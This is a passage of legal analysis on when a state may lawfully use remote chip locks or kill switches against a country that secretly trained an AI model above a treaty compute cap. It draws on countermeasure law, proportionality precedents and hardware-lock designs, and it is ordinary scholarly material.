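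The disabling state has some protection even in variant 2. A dispute is not pending before an arbitral tribunal until the parties have set up the tribunal, which can take months. Referring the matter to the Security Council does not make it pending before a tribunal either. Once the tribunal exists, the disabling state can ask it to order the leaving state to preserve its records, admit inspectors or stop copying the model. If the leaving state ignores such an order or refuses to appear, Article 52(4) lets the disabling state resume the shutdown.

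The larger obstacle for the leaving state may be finding a tribunal. After it exits, it normally can't bring new cases under the treaty's dispute clause, unless the treaty provides otherwise. It could file before its exit takes effect. Nicaragua sued Colombia under a regional dispute-settlement treaty in November 2013, one day before Colombia's withdrawal from that treaty took effect, and the International Court of Justice later held that it had jurisdiction. But in variant 2 nobody has locked the chips by exit day, so to file in time the leaving state would have to start a case about a run that it wants to keep secret.

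### Dispute procedures that still apply

The disabling state must respect any agreed dispute procedure that still applies between the two states, because under Article 50(2)(a) a state cannot suspend one as a countermeasure. The procedure covers both the original breach and the legality of the response, so the disabling state cannot refuse to appear before a treaty panel on the ground that the leaving state broke the treaty first.

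The International Court of Justice has upheld this principle more than once. In a 1972 aviation dispute between India and Pakistan, it held that a state could not disable a treaty's jurisdiction clause by unilaterally suspending the treaty, because one purpose of the clause might be to test whether the suspension was valid. In the 1980 case about the American hostages in Tehran, it said that an alleged breach of the friendship treaty between Iran and the United States would not prevent either country from invoking the treaty's dispute provisions.

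A duty to attend a panel does not by itself forbid a shutdown before the panel rules. To forbid one, the AI treaty would have to bar countermeasures until the panel has ruled. To protect former parties, the treaty would also have to keep the procedure in force after withdrawal. The remaining parties might welcome that too, because the leaving state would still have to answer their claims about breaches during the notice period.

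### Proving a hidden training run

A state that takes countermeasures must prove the breach, which Mexico could not do in Corn Products. International law sets no single standard of proof. According to CCDCOE's *Countermeasures*, tribunals tend to require "clear and convincing evidence", which in practice means that the claim must be substantially more likely to be true than not.

Governments have described a lower threshold for deciding to act. Canada requires "reasonable grounds to believe" that the other state was responsible, and does not think the injured state must supply the detailed evidence a court would need. Norway says a state should be confident of its attribution but need not publish sensitive details. These standards help a government decide whether to act, but meeting them does not make a shutdown lawful if there was no breach.

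In variant 2, the disabling state would need evidence of four facts:

1. The chips were on the leaving state's territory, or otherwise covered by its duty under the treaty.
2. They were training a model and not just running existing ones.
3. A single training run exceeded the cap, as opposed to several separate runs that each stayed below it.
4. The run exceeded the cap while the treaty still bound the state.

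Different sources would support different parts of this case. Scher and colleagues suggest locating hidden chips through means such as supply chain records, electricity monitoring, inspections and whistleblowers. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, 20,000 chips use about 28 megawatts. Electricity records could therefore show that a data center was busy from June 1 to July 30, but not what its chips were doing. License logs from the remote locks would be similarly limited. To prove training, the disabling state would probably need the engineer's records from inside the project, which would be much more convincing if their dates matched the electricity use.

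The disabling state might not need direct proof of every fact. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice allowed a state to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence when another state's exclusive control of its territory prevented direct proof. The inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt. This reasoning applies well to a secret data center, but a high electricity bill alone would fall far short of the Court's standard.

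Drafters can make a breach easier to prove by prohibiting something more visible than a training run. The 2025 draft bans clusters of more than 16 high-end chips outside monitored sites. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the draft's training cap. An inspector who found 20,000 undeclared chips would have proof of a breach without knowing what anyone had trained on them. The disabling state would still have to match its demands to that breach, which ended at the latest when the leaving state withdrew.

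If the evidence turns out to be wrong, the state that disabled the chips has committed the wrongful act. Dias notes that good faith might reduce its responsibility but would not remove it. At $3 per chip-hour, a mistaken shutdown of all 100,000 chips would cost about $7.2 million a day in lost computing time, or $216 million over 30 days.

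## How much computing power may be disabled

Suppose another party can prove the secret run in variant 2 and has demanded that the leaving state delete the model, but that state refuses. The other party must decide how many of the 100,000 chips to lock. Under Article 51 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a countermeasure must be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the wrongful act and "the rights in question". If the other party locks far too many chips, it commits a wrongful act of its own, even if it gave proper warning and had good evidence.

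### What Article 51 compares

Article 51 starts from the injury the breach caused, then takes into account the gravity of the breach and the "rights in question". A deliberate secret run counts for more than a small miscalculation by a company. According to the International Law Commission's commentary in *Countermeasures*, the rights in question include those of the state that broke the law, so the leaving state's right to use its own computers also matters. A tribunal may also consider the position of other states affected by the shutdown.

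The Commission's 1996 draft was looser, prohibiting only countermeasures "out of proportion" to the gravity and effects of the wrongful act. The Commission chose the stricter wording in 2001 because it worried that a negative test might allow too much latitude. The Articles are not a treaty, but a state that disables computing power could hardly avoid Article 51 on that ground. In 2002 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body called proportionality a recognized principle of customary law and noted that the United States had acknowledged it.

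A countermeasure need not resemble the breach, so a state could answer unlawful AI training by suspending a fishing agreement. But the Commission thought that a response was more likely to be proportionate if it concerned the same obligation or a closely related one. This favors chip locks, because a tribunal can compare the computing power they disable with the computing power used in the unlawful training.

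### How tribunals have made the comparison

The reprisal in the Naulilaa case was easy to judge disproportionate. After the deaths of three Germans, the German colonial army attacked six Portuguese forts, according to the abstract of *L'affaire Naulilaa entre le Portugal et l'Allemagne, 1914-1933* (2013). The arbitrators left open whether a reprisal must roughly match the offense. They held only that a reprisal "out of all proportion" to its cause is unlawful. This outer limit gives little guidance on a shutdown two or three times as large as the breach.

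A more useful precedent is the United Nations' *Case concerning the Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946* (1978), an arbitration between the United States and France. Pan American World Airways planned to resume flights from the American West Coast to Paris via London in May 1978, six times a week in each direction. In London the passengers would change from a Boeing 747 to a smaller 727. France refused permission because it believed the two countries' air agreement did not allow a change of aircraft size in a third country. On May 3 French police surrounded a Pan Am plane at Orly Airport, and the captain had to return to London without letting the passengers off.

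The United States proposed arbitration the next day. On May 31 its Civil Aeronautics Board ordered Air France to stop its three weekly flights between Paris and Los Angeles for as long as France kept out the Pan Am service. The order was due to take effect on July 12 but never did, because the two governments signed an arbitration agreement on July 11.

France argued that the ban would have cost Air France far more than Pan Am had lost. It also objected that the United States was banning undisputed flights in response to a refusal of disputed ones. But the ban affected only three flights a week, while the French refusal affected six. The arbitrators did not have enough evidence to compare the losses, and they did not think losses alone could decide whether the ban was proportionate. They also weighed the principle at stake, because the United States had based its general air transport policy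 on agreements with many other countries. They concluded that the ban did not appear "clearly disproportionate", but conceded that this was "a very approximative appreciation".

The award helps a state that disables chips, because it allows a tribunal to look beyond measurable loss. But it has weaknesses as authority, because the two governments had agreed that this part of the decision would be advisory, and Paul Reuter, the arbitrator France had chosen, accepted the legal reasoning but had serious doubts about the result. He thought a tribunal should judge questions of principle by their probable effects. On that view, the disabling state would have to show the likely effects of the secret run.

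In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice (1997) used the same kind of reasoning against the state that took the countermeasure. After Hungary abandoned the joint dam project, Czechoslovakia diverted 80 to 90 percent of the river's water into a canal on its own territory. The Court recognized that Czechoslovakia had invested vast sums and would have lost heavily if the works had gone unused, but it did not weigh those losses against Hungary's. It held the diversion disproportionate because Czechoslovakia had taken control of a shared resource and deprived Hungary of an equitable share of the river, with continuing effects on the ecology of the Hungarian bank.

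The leaving state could also cite the Court's remark that Hungary did not lose its basic right to a share of the water by breaching the treaty. By analogy, a state that trains one model unlawfully does not lose its right to use computers. The Court also held that Hungary's agreement to a diversion as part of the joint project did not authorize Czechoslovakia to divert so much water on its own. A state that accepted chip locks under shared control could likewise argue that it had not authorized one party to order a shutdown on its own.

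The comparison with the Danube is imperfect because the Court relied on a special rule that states along a river have equal rights in it, and no such rule covers chips. It is unclear which side this difference helps. The leaving state cannot claim a fair share of a common resource, but the chips belong to it or its companies, which may give it an even stronger claim to keep using them.

### The secret run in chip-days

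The disabling state could match the secret run's 1.2 million chip-days by locking 20,000 chips for 60 days. Locking all 100,000 chips for 180 days would remove 18 million chip-days, 15 times as much. The costs below assume $3 per chip-hour.

| Chips locked | Days | Chip-days removed | Multiple of the secret run | Value of the computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 60 | 1.2 million | 1 | $86 million |
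| 100,000 | 12 | 1.2 million | 1 | $86 million |
| 20,000 | 180 | 3.6 million | 3 | $259 million |
| 100,000 | 60 | 6 million | 5 | $432 million |
| 100,000 | 180 | 18 million | 15 | $1.3 billion |

These multiples would probably influence a tribunal but could not settle the case. Chip-days measure how much unlawful computing the leaving state did, while the test under Article 51 is how badly the breach injured the other parties. Two runs of 1.2 million chip-days would score the same even if one produced a mediocre model that harmed nobody and the other produced a model that could break into foreign power grids.

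The total also doesn't show how much of a country's computing stops at once. In a country with 100,000 AI chips, locking 20,000 of them for 60 days removes 1.2 million chip-days, and so does locking all of them for 12 days. But the first shutdown leaves four-fifths of the country's AI computing running, while the second stops all of it, including work unrelated to the breach. A tribunal that followed the Danube judgment would probably consider the second more severe.

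The two sides might disagree about the size of the breach. The leaving state could argue that only the computing above the cap was unlawful. This would hardly matter under the low cap in the 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, because almost all of the secret run was above that cap. But if the cap were half the size of the run, the excess would be 600,000 chip-days, and every multiple in the table would double. The other parties would reply that the treaty prohibited the whole run, because nobody could lawfully carry out any part of a project designed to exceed the cap.

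Another difficulty is that nobody knows the total in advance, because a countermeasure is supposed to last until the leaving state complies, and that state therefore partly controls its length. If another party locked all 100,000 chips and the leaving state deleted the model three days later, the shutdown would have removed only 300,000 chip-days, a quarter of the secret run. If the leaving state did not comply, the shutdown would exceed the secret run on the thirteenth day. The disabling state would be wise to start with fewer chips and keep reviewing the total.

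Several parties might also act at once. If the treaty has 12 parties and the breach injured all the others, each of the 11 could claim its own right to respond. Eleven responses of 1.2 million chip-days each would total 13.2 million, all for the same 60 days of training. Article 51 does not directly address this, but a tribunal would probably look at the combined effect, since otherwise governments could avoid the limit by dividing a disproportionate shutdown among themselves.

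The comparison is easier while the breach continues. In variant 3, if the cap still binds the leaving state, that state is training unlawfully on all 100,000 chips, and locking them all removes one chip-day of computing for each chip-day of unlawful training. The arbitrators in the air dispute wrote that countermeasures aim "to restore equality between the Parties", and this lock does so fairly exactly. In variant 4, if the duty to surrender the chips still applies, a temporary lock takes less from the leaving state than the treaty itself requires.

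### Injury already suffered or danger

The hardest disagreement in variant 2 is about what to weigh the shutdown against. Lawyers for the leaving state would first point out that "injury suffered" is in the past tense, and nobody has died or lost money because of the secret run. On this view, even 1.2 million chip-days is a generous allowance, and a shutdown that costs $1.3 billion is plainly excessive.

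Lawyers for the disabling state would answer that governments negotiated the cap to prevent a catastrophe, so it makes little sense to wait for one before measuring the breach. Violations of arms control treaties rarely cause measurable losses. If only such losses mattered, a state could break these treaties and face almost no response.

The text gives the disabling state considerable support. Under the Commission's commentary in *Countermeasures*, tribunals should consider "the importance of the interest protected by the rule infringed" as well as the amount of harm. The tribunal in the air arbitration did much the same. If the parties adopted the cap because they feared that a very large model could escape human control, they were protecting an interest at least as important as a country's aviation policy.

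But the commentary also relates proportionality "primarily to the injury suffered", with the gravity of the wrongful act and the rights in question as further criteria. The importance of the rule can therefore justify a larger response than the proven loss would, but the injury remains the starting point. The secret run caused a kind of injury, because it destroyed the other parties' assurance that everyone was obeying the cap. How much computing power may be disabled in response is a matter of judgment.

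The danger must also come from the breach. The secret run produced one model. The other parties may count the danger of that model and the damage to their trust in the treaty, but not the danger of the larger models that the leaving state has been training lawfully since its exit.

Evidence about the secret model could therefore greatly affect how many chips a state may lock. If tests showed that it could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, the disabling state would have a respectable argument for locking several times as many chips as the run used. A general warning that advanced AI may be dangerous would carry less weight, since it would apply to many lawful models too.

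Under current legal authorities, locking 20,000 chips for about 60 days looks fairly safe. A shutdown 15 times that size would be hard to defend without strong evidence of danger, and perhaps even with it. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about cases in between. The parties to an AI treaty could reduce the uncertainty by agreeing on a limit in advance, such as twice the chip-days involved in the breach, with a higher limit if an independent panel found the model dangerous.

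### Locking more chips because the first lock failed

A small shutdown may not work. If 20,000 chips were locked, the leaving state would still have 80,000, and it might wait rather than delete the model. The disabling state would then want to argue that it may lock as many chips as it takes to change the leaving state's mind.

Some governments have taken roughly this position. According to Dias, the United States, Ireland and Japan have argued that proportionality should take into account what is needed to induce compliance, so a countermeasure could be more serious than the original breach. Denmark seems to agree, as does the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 guide to the international law of cyber operations. Austria went further in 1992 and suggested that necessity should be the "true criterion" instead of proportionality.

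The Commission rejected this approach. It wrote that proportionality limits even countermeasures that genuinely aim at compliance. In a 2009 decision on American cotton subsidies, a World Trade Organization arbitrator likewise treated the purpose of countermeasures and their permissible level as separate questions. Dias also favors the Commission's view and warns that the alternative could legitimize punishment and make conflicts more likely to escalate.

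The Commission's position seems right for chip locks. If resistance justified a larger shutdown, the most stubborn government would face the harshest response, even if its breach were minor. The disabling state could go from disabling 20,000 chips to disabling 100,000 without learning anything new about the secret run. Under the Commission's rule, however, a proportionate shutdown may be too weak to achieve its purpose.

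Milder alternatives can still count against the disabling state. In Archer Daniels Midland, the arbitrators held Mexico's tax disproportionate because Mexico could have pressed the United States by other means that did not harm protected investors. But in an opinion published by the International Court of Justice (1997), a judge in the Danube case wrote that Czechoslovakia did not have to show that it had no other option, because that test belongs to the separate defense of necessity.

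These views are partly compatible. The disabling state does not have to prove that locking chips was its only possible response. But if it knew that the leaving state was running the secret model on 5,000 particular chips, a tribunal might well ask why it locked all 100,000.

### Limits that apply at any scale

Article 50(1) rules out some countermeasures even if they are small, most obviously those that involve the threat or use of force. Dias takes this to cover minor uses of military force, which some writers dispute, and cyber operations that amount to force. A command that disabled the cooling system and set the data center on fire might well amount to force, unlike a lock that only stops chips from working. Article 50 would then prohibit the command even if it destroyed only 100 chips. The disabling state also could not threaten to bomb the data center if engineers removed the locks.

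A countermeasure must not affect obligations to protect fundamental human rights either. This idea is older than modern human rights treaties. In 1928, the Naulilaa arbitrators said that "the requirements of humanity" limit reprisals. The Commission also cited a 1997 comment by the United Nations committee on economic and social rights, which distinguished putting pressure on a country's governing elite from inflicting suffering on its most vulnerable people.

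Lawyers disagree about which rights are fundamental. They generally accept that the term includes rights that a government may not suspend even in an emergency, such as the right to life. Dias argues that the test should be broader and should depend on whether the countermeasure would breach any human rights obligation of the state taking it.

### A data center that also serves hospitals

Suppose 5,000 of the withdrawing state's chips run software that hospitals use to read scans and dispatch ambulances. If another party locks those chips without warning, patients may die. The party could not justify this by arguing that the 5,000 chips were only a small part of a proportionate shutdown.

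The state taking the countermeasure could, however, argue that it owed the patients no human rights obligation. Human rights treaties mostly protect people within a state's jurisdiction, and governments disagree about whether that includes people in another country who are harmed by a remote operation. Dias acknowledges that jurisdiction may be a significant limit in practice. If the argument succeeded, Article 50(1)(b) might not protect the patients, because there would be no obligation for the countermeasure to affect.

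This would be a poor basis for locking a hospital's chips. A tribunal could still count the deaths when it assessed proportionality, and it would probably be reluctant to accept that a state may do remotely what it could not do to patients at home. In variant 2 the disabling state also has little reason to take the risk, because it needs to lock only 20,000 chips to match the secret run, and 95,000 do no hospital work.

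A lock that works on individual chips can leave the hospital software running, but only if the disabling state knows which chips the software runs on. Cloud companies move work between machines all the time, so that information may be out of date within a day. If the lock can only stop a whole data center, the disabling state may have to choose a different data center. Dias recommends extra precaution for cyber countermeasures because computer systems are so interconnected. Here, that could mean asking the operator which services depend on the chips and allowing time to move those services.

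The leaving state might exploit this by spreading hospital software across all its data centers to shield them. A tribunal might hold that against the government when deciding how much disruption the disabling state should have foreseen. But patients do not lose their right to life because their government behaved badly, and the disabling state would still have to arrange the shutdown so that the hospitals could keep working.

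### Customers in third states

Suppose also that customers in other countries rent 10,000 of the chips. As in Corn Products, the leaving state's wrongful act would not excuse a breach of obligations owed to anyone else. The Commission distinguished such breaches from incidental harm. If a state suspends a trade agreement as a countermeasure, foreign companies may lose business or go bankrupt, but they cannot complain under international law unless they have rights of their own.

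If a foreign software company loses access to 2,000 rented chips, the shutdown harms its interests, and it may have a claim against the data center under its contract, but the disabling state probably owed it nothing. Locking the chips would be a breach, however, if the disabling state had promised the company's government, in a digital trade agreement, not to interrupt computing services that its companies use. The leaving state's secret run would not excuse that breach.

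Third states could also have rights without a special agreement. If a foreign government used some of the chips to run its tax system, shutting them down might violate the rule against intervention in its affairs, although the disabling state could answer that it did not intend to coerce that government. Dias notes that some effects may be too remote or unforeseeable to count as a breach. That defense would be weak if the disabling state had seen the customer list beforehand.

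Harm to a third state can make a shutdown disproportionate even where that state has no right to complain, because the Commission allowed tribunals to consider the position of other affected states. The disabling state could reduce that harm by not locking the 10,000 rented chips. The leaving state might then cancel the foreign contracts and use those chips for its own training, so the disabling state would need a way to check who was using them.

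## Reversibility and when the shutdown must end

In variant 2, another party could probably justify locking 20,000 chips until the leaving state deletes its secretly trained model, but not locking them permanently, because a countermeasure must end once the state it targets has made up for its breach. This limit is a problem for the disabling state, which is probably more worried about the next model than the old one.

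### What Articles 49 and 53 require

Article 49(2) lets a state taking countermeasures leave its own obligations unperformed only "for the time being", and Article 49(3) requires it to act, as far as possible, in a way that lets it resume performing them. Under Article 53, it must end the countermeasures once the other state has met its duties of cessation and reparation.

The International Law Commission borrowed the idea behind Article 49(3) from the Vienna Convention, according to *Countermeasures*. A state that suspends a treaty must not do anything in the meantime that would prevent the treaty from coming back into force. By analogy, a state that can choose between several lawful and effective countermeasures should pick one it can reverse.

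The Commission wrote that the duty to choose reversible measures "is not absolute", because a state cannot always undo every effect of a countermeasure. For example, if a state withholds a required notice of some activity, sending it after the activity is over achieves nothing. But the Commission also wrote that inflicting irreparable damage could amount to punishment, which is not a lawful aim of countermeasures. The disabling state therefore has some room for lasting side effects, but very little for deliberate permanent damage.

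### The Danube diversion

In 1997, after finding Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube disproportionate, the International Court of Justice mentioned another condition, that a countermeasure must aim to induce compliance and "must therefore be reversible". The Court said it did not need to decide whether the diversion met this condition. It apparently regarded reversibility as a requirement, but it never explained how easily a state must be able to undo a countermeasure.

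One dissenting judge did consider the point and concluded that the diversion was reversible (*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Vereshchetin*, 1997). He relied on a November 1992 report by experts working for the European Communities, who thought the structures, apart from some underground parts, could in theory be removed for at least 30 percent of the construction cost. He thought reversibility had little to do with Hungary's suspicion that Czechoslovakia had intended to act alone all along.

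A dissent is weak authority, and nobody removed the works. The Court itself thought the two countries could keep them as part of a jointly run system. Still, if a river diversion can count as reversible at that cost, a chip lock that reopens with a digital license should easily count too. Destroying a chip's circuits should not count as reversible, because the owner can only replace the chip.

### Locks that reopen

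*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a lock made of thousands of small security circuits spread across each chip. Each circuit holds an allowance of computing, which starts at zero when the chip powers on, falls with every operation and rises when the circuit receives a valid license. If the allowance runs out, the circuit stops performing a small but essential function, such as addition, and the chip no longer computes correctly. To restart the chip, the owner sends a random number generated by each circuit to whoever holds the signing key, who returns licenses that work only for those numbers.

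This design suits Article 49(3) well because it doesn't break anything in the chip. The disabling state could unlock a data center that the leaving state had disconnected from the internet, because licenses can travel by any channel, as *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out. Petrie suggests satellite links or hand-carried storage devices.

The lock is reversible only while a copy of the key exists. Petrie warns that destroying every copy would disable the chips permanently, and recommends keeping backups in several places. A government that locked 20,000 chips and then lost its only key could not end the shutdown, even if it had meant the shutdown to be temporary.

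Shared control causes a different problem. If a chip needs approval from every treaty party to run, any one of them can stop it but none can restart it alone. The disabling state could do its part under Article 53 by approving new licenses, and the chips would still stay off if another party refused. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss a safeguard that could have a similar effect, in which two rival blocs each supply a security processor and the device locks down if the processors' outputs differ. This protects each bloc against hidden flaws in the other's design, but a fault in one processor could keep the chips locked after both blocs wanted them to run.

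### Caps on speed or networking

The disabling state could also slow the chips down rather than lock them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that drop to a reduced capacity when a license expires and return to full use with a new one. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) describes a scheme in which chips without a license run at 1 percent of normal performance. At that speed, 20,000 chips do the work of 200, so the cap is hardly milder than a full lock.

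A limit on the connections between chips is more selective. With 2025 methods, training a large model requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model does. Scher and colleagues therefore let their treaty's technical body restrict these connections. Data centers could then keep running existing models, so a hospital's software would probably continue to work, but they could not easily train new ones.

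Such limits may not remain effective for long. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, cite work by Google DeepMind researchers who trained models with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed. A networking limit could also be evidence against the disabling state in variant 2, because blocking only new training makes it look as though the state wants to enforce the old cap.

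### Switches that destroy function

Some designs would disable a chip permanently. Ansari describes a proposed enclosure that blows microscopic fuses if it detects tampering. The mutual switches in Scher and colleagues' notes to the 2025 draft would also shut off clusters permanently.

Proposals do not always make clear whether a shutdown would be temporary or permanent. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements in *How to Catch a GPU* and found kill switches in four, but that term alone does not show whether the chips could be restarted. Their own last resort is to cut the power to a whole facility. That is easy to reverse, but it requires control of the building, which the other parties would probably lose when a state left the treaty.

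The options are at very different stages of development:

| Option | Can the chips resume work? | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| License lock added by a software update | Yes | Deployable within a year, but with low resistance to tampering (Al Ramiah and colleagues) |
| License lock built into the chip | Yes, if the key survives | Needs research and has no working prototype (Ansari) |
| Slower connections installed in a data center | Yes | Less than a year (Al Ramiah and colleagues) |
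| Connection limits built into the chip | Yes, if the design allows someone to lift them | Speculative (Ansari) |
| Fuses that disable the chip | No | Needs research (Ansari) |

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) already aimed for a software lock that manufacturers could deploy within a year, ideally on chips they had already sold. The lock's weakness matters here because a state that has left the treaty has physical possession of the chips and a strong reason to break the lock.

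Stronger locks will take longer to introduce. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop hardware controls, and that it would take another 4 years for enough chips to contain them. If work began in 2026, enough chips would have the controls between 2031 and 2034. Control shared by several governments may be further off, since Ansari found no prototype and rated it speculative.

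### Judging the permanent switch

Destroying 20,000 chips would be very hard to justify under Article 49(3) if the state that disabled them could have locked them instead. The notes to the 2025 draft include a renewable license as an alternative to the permanent switch, so governments that installed the switch would have chosen the option harder to defend as a countermeasure.

The disabling state might reply that it had no other way to carry out the shutdown. The words "as far as possible" give this argument some force. But the state would usually have other ways to apply pressure, such as suspending a trade agreement, and the Commission's warning about irreparable damage would still apply.

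A state that destroys the chips might also offer to pay for them. At the price Scher and colleagues give for 2025, 20,000 chips cost about $625 million, so the damage would be expensive but perhaps reparable. This argument is better, but it holds only if the leaving state can buy replacements. A government willing to destroy a rival's chips would probably also try to stop others from selling the rival new ones.

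Destroying the chips is also a poor way to induce compliance, because the leaving state has little reason to delete its model if doing so won't get the chips back. The disabling state could threaten to destroy another 20,000, but then the pressure would come from the threat of further damage, and destroying the first 20,000 would look like punishment. A permanent switch therefore almost certainly fails Article 49(3) where a reversible lock is available, and it probably fails even where none is.

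A reversible lock with fuses is a harder case. The disabling state might only lock the chips, but the fuses might then blow when the leaving state's engineers try to remove the lock. The disabling state can argue that the engineers caused the damage. The leaving state can answer that it was entitled to work on its own chips after the exit, and that the disabling state knew what would happen. A clear warning would strengthen the disabling state's position. Switching the fuses off before locking the chips would be safer, if the design allows it.

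### What the leaving state gets back

If another party locks 20,000 chips on May 1 and unlocks them 60 days later, the chips work as before. Developers normally save copies of a model during training, so they can usually resume an interrupted run from the last copy, perhaps losing a few hours' work.

But nobody can give back the 60 days. The leaving state has lost the equivalent of 12 days' work by all its chips, which would be a modest delay for most countries.

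A larger shutdown could permanently change a country's position. Finke assumes that American models are around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If another party locked all of a state's chips for 180 days, the state could lose most of a lead that size, and unlocking the chips would not restore it. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically have a life cycle of only a few years, so chips locked for three years might also be hardly worth using once they were unlocked.

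### The obligation or its effects

Whether these losses count against the disabling state depends on what has to be reversible. Article 49(3) refers to resuming "performance of the obligations in question". In *Countermeasures*, the Commission similarly wrote that the effects should be as reversible as possible "in terms of future legal relations between the two States". On this reading, the disabling state has suspended its duty to respect the leaving state's sovereignty and resumes that duty when it unlocks the chips, so the lost months are irrelevant to Article 49(3).

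This reading permits too much if it is the whole test. A state could destroy all 100,000 chips on Monday and respect the other state's sovereignty again on Tuesday. It would have resumed performance but done the kind of permanent damage that the Commission warned about. The Commission also wrote that countermeasures should not create situations that nobody can rectify, however the other state responds. In 1997 the International Court said that the measure itself must be reversible, and Vereshchetin looked at the physical structures as well as the legal position.

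A reading that requires every practical effect of a countermeasure to be reversible is too strict, because almost any countermeasure makes the target lose time or business that it never recovers. After European governments banned Yugoslav flights in 1998, for example, lifting the ban could not restore the flights that passengers had missed.

A sensible middle position is that the disabling state must leave the chips intact and be able to end the shutdown. Losses that come only from the passage of time would then matter mainly for proportionality. Vereshchetin made the related point that a state suffers less damage the sooner it resumes its obligations. In variant 2, the leaving state could shorten the shutdown by deleting the model quickly. That argument is less persuasive if the state honestly denies that the secret run took place and no tribunal can decide whether it did.

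On this view, a reversible lock satisfies Article 49(3) even if it sets the leaving state back several months, but a destructive switch does not. The disabling state should still avoid lasting harm where it can easily do so. For instance, it could give engineers an hour to save their work before the chips stop, provided they could not defeat the lock in that time.

### A temporary measure with a lasting aim

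The disabling state may not want to end the shutdown, because it fears what the leaving state will train next and the lock protects it only while the chips are off. But in variant 2 the leaving state owes only reparation for the secret run. Once it has made reparation, Article 53 requires the disabling state to unlock the chips, even if the leaving state is about to start an enormous training run on them.

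The leaving state no longer owes an assurance that it will not train above the cap again, so its refusal to give one would not justify extending the lock. Even where a state does owe such an assurance, the Commission doubted that a refusal would often justify countermeasures.

The other party could instead keep the chips locked because it does not believe that the leaving state has deleted every copy of the model. But hidden copies are hard to rule out, so a demand for certainty could keep the chips locked indefinitely. The other party would have a stronger case if it asked in advance for specific evidence, such as access to storage logs and interviews with the engineers, and unlocked the chips once it received that evidence.

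A tribunal could also ask whether the leaving state had used the secret model to train another one. Developers can transfer much of a large model's ability to a smaller one by training the smaller model on the large model's outputs. If the leaving state did this before deleting the original, the other parties could argue that it had kept part of what it gained from the breach. The tribunal might accept this argument for a close copy made during the notice period, but probably not for every later model that benefited slightly.

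A hidden motive does not necessarily make the shutdown unlawful. Article 49(1) requires the disabling state to act in order to induce compliance, but governments rarely act for a single reason. The state could reasonably welcome a delay in the leaving state's training while also wanting the old model deleted. The best evidence of its purpose will probably be how it responds when the leaving state complies. Its claim that it sought reparation is believable if it unlocks the chips promptly, but a tribunal may conclude that it wanted to stop future training all along if it makes a new demand each time the last one is met.

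The conflict is smaller when the leaving state still owes the other parties what they want. In variant 3, the lock could last until the following March 1 if the short notice only delayed the exit. In variant 4, if the duty to surrender the chips continues after the exit, the lock may last until the state hands them over, after which it has no chips to unlock.

A treaty can tie the length of a shutdown to the danger. Under the 2025 draft, a Protective Action ends when the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has stopped, when the state surrenders or destroys its chip clusters, or when the acting party decides that the threat has passed. The law of countermeasures instead requires the shutdown to end once the withdrawing state has made reparation, even if the danger remains.

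### Variant 2 after the leaving state complies

Suppose the other party locks 20,000 chips on May 1. On June 15 the leaving state deletes the model in front of inspectors, admits that it broke the treaty and pays $5 million toward the other party's emergency work on its computer networks. No other provable loss remains. The other party must unlock the chips as soon as it can issue the licenses. It might have had to unlock them earlier if the leaving state had brought the dispute before a tribunal.

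If the other party refuses, it commits a wrongful act from that day. At $3 per chip-hour, the shutdown of the 20,000 chips costs $1.44 million a day in lost computing time. The leaving state could claim compensation and, after making the necessary demands, consider countermeasures of its own.

The shutdown would have achieved only part of what the other party wanted. The secret model would be gone, but the leaving state would have kept training on its other 80,000 chips for the 45 days the lock lasted, using 3.6 million chip-days, three times as many as the secret run used.

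Licenses that expire raise a further difficulty. Suppose the other party renewed each chip's license every 30 days until May 1. If it needed the law of countermeasures to justify the first stop, it could not send one last license on June 15 and let the chips stop again in July without a new breach to justify the second. It would have to keep renewing the licenses as before or let the leaving state remove the locks. None of this applies if stopping the renewals was retorsion from the beginning.

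After unlocking the chips, the other party can still respond to the leaving state's next training run. It can refuse to sell the state new chips unless an agreement requires the sale, and it can ask for an assessment of the run under the duty to prevent harm. If the leaving state breaches that duty or any other, the other party may take new countermeasures, limited to that breach.

The state that locked the chips can also negotiate. It could offer access to new chips in return for a new cap, and the leaving state would be free to refuse. But it could not have kept the 20,000 chips locked after June 15 to improve its bargaining position. If negotiations fail, it can ask the UN Security Council to act. The Council can order measures against a threat to peace without first finding a breach, though a permanent member could veto them.
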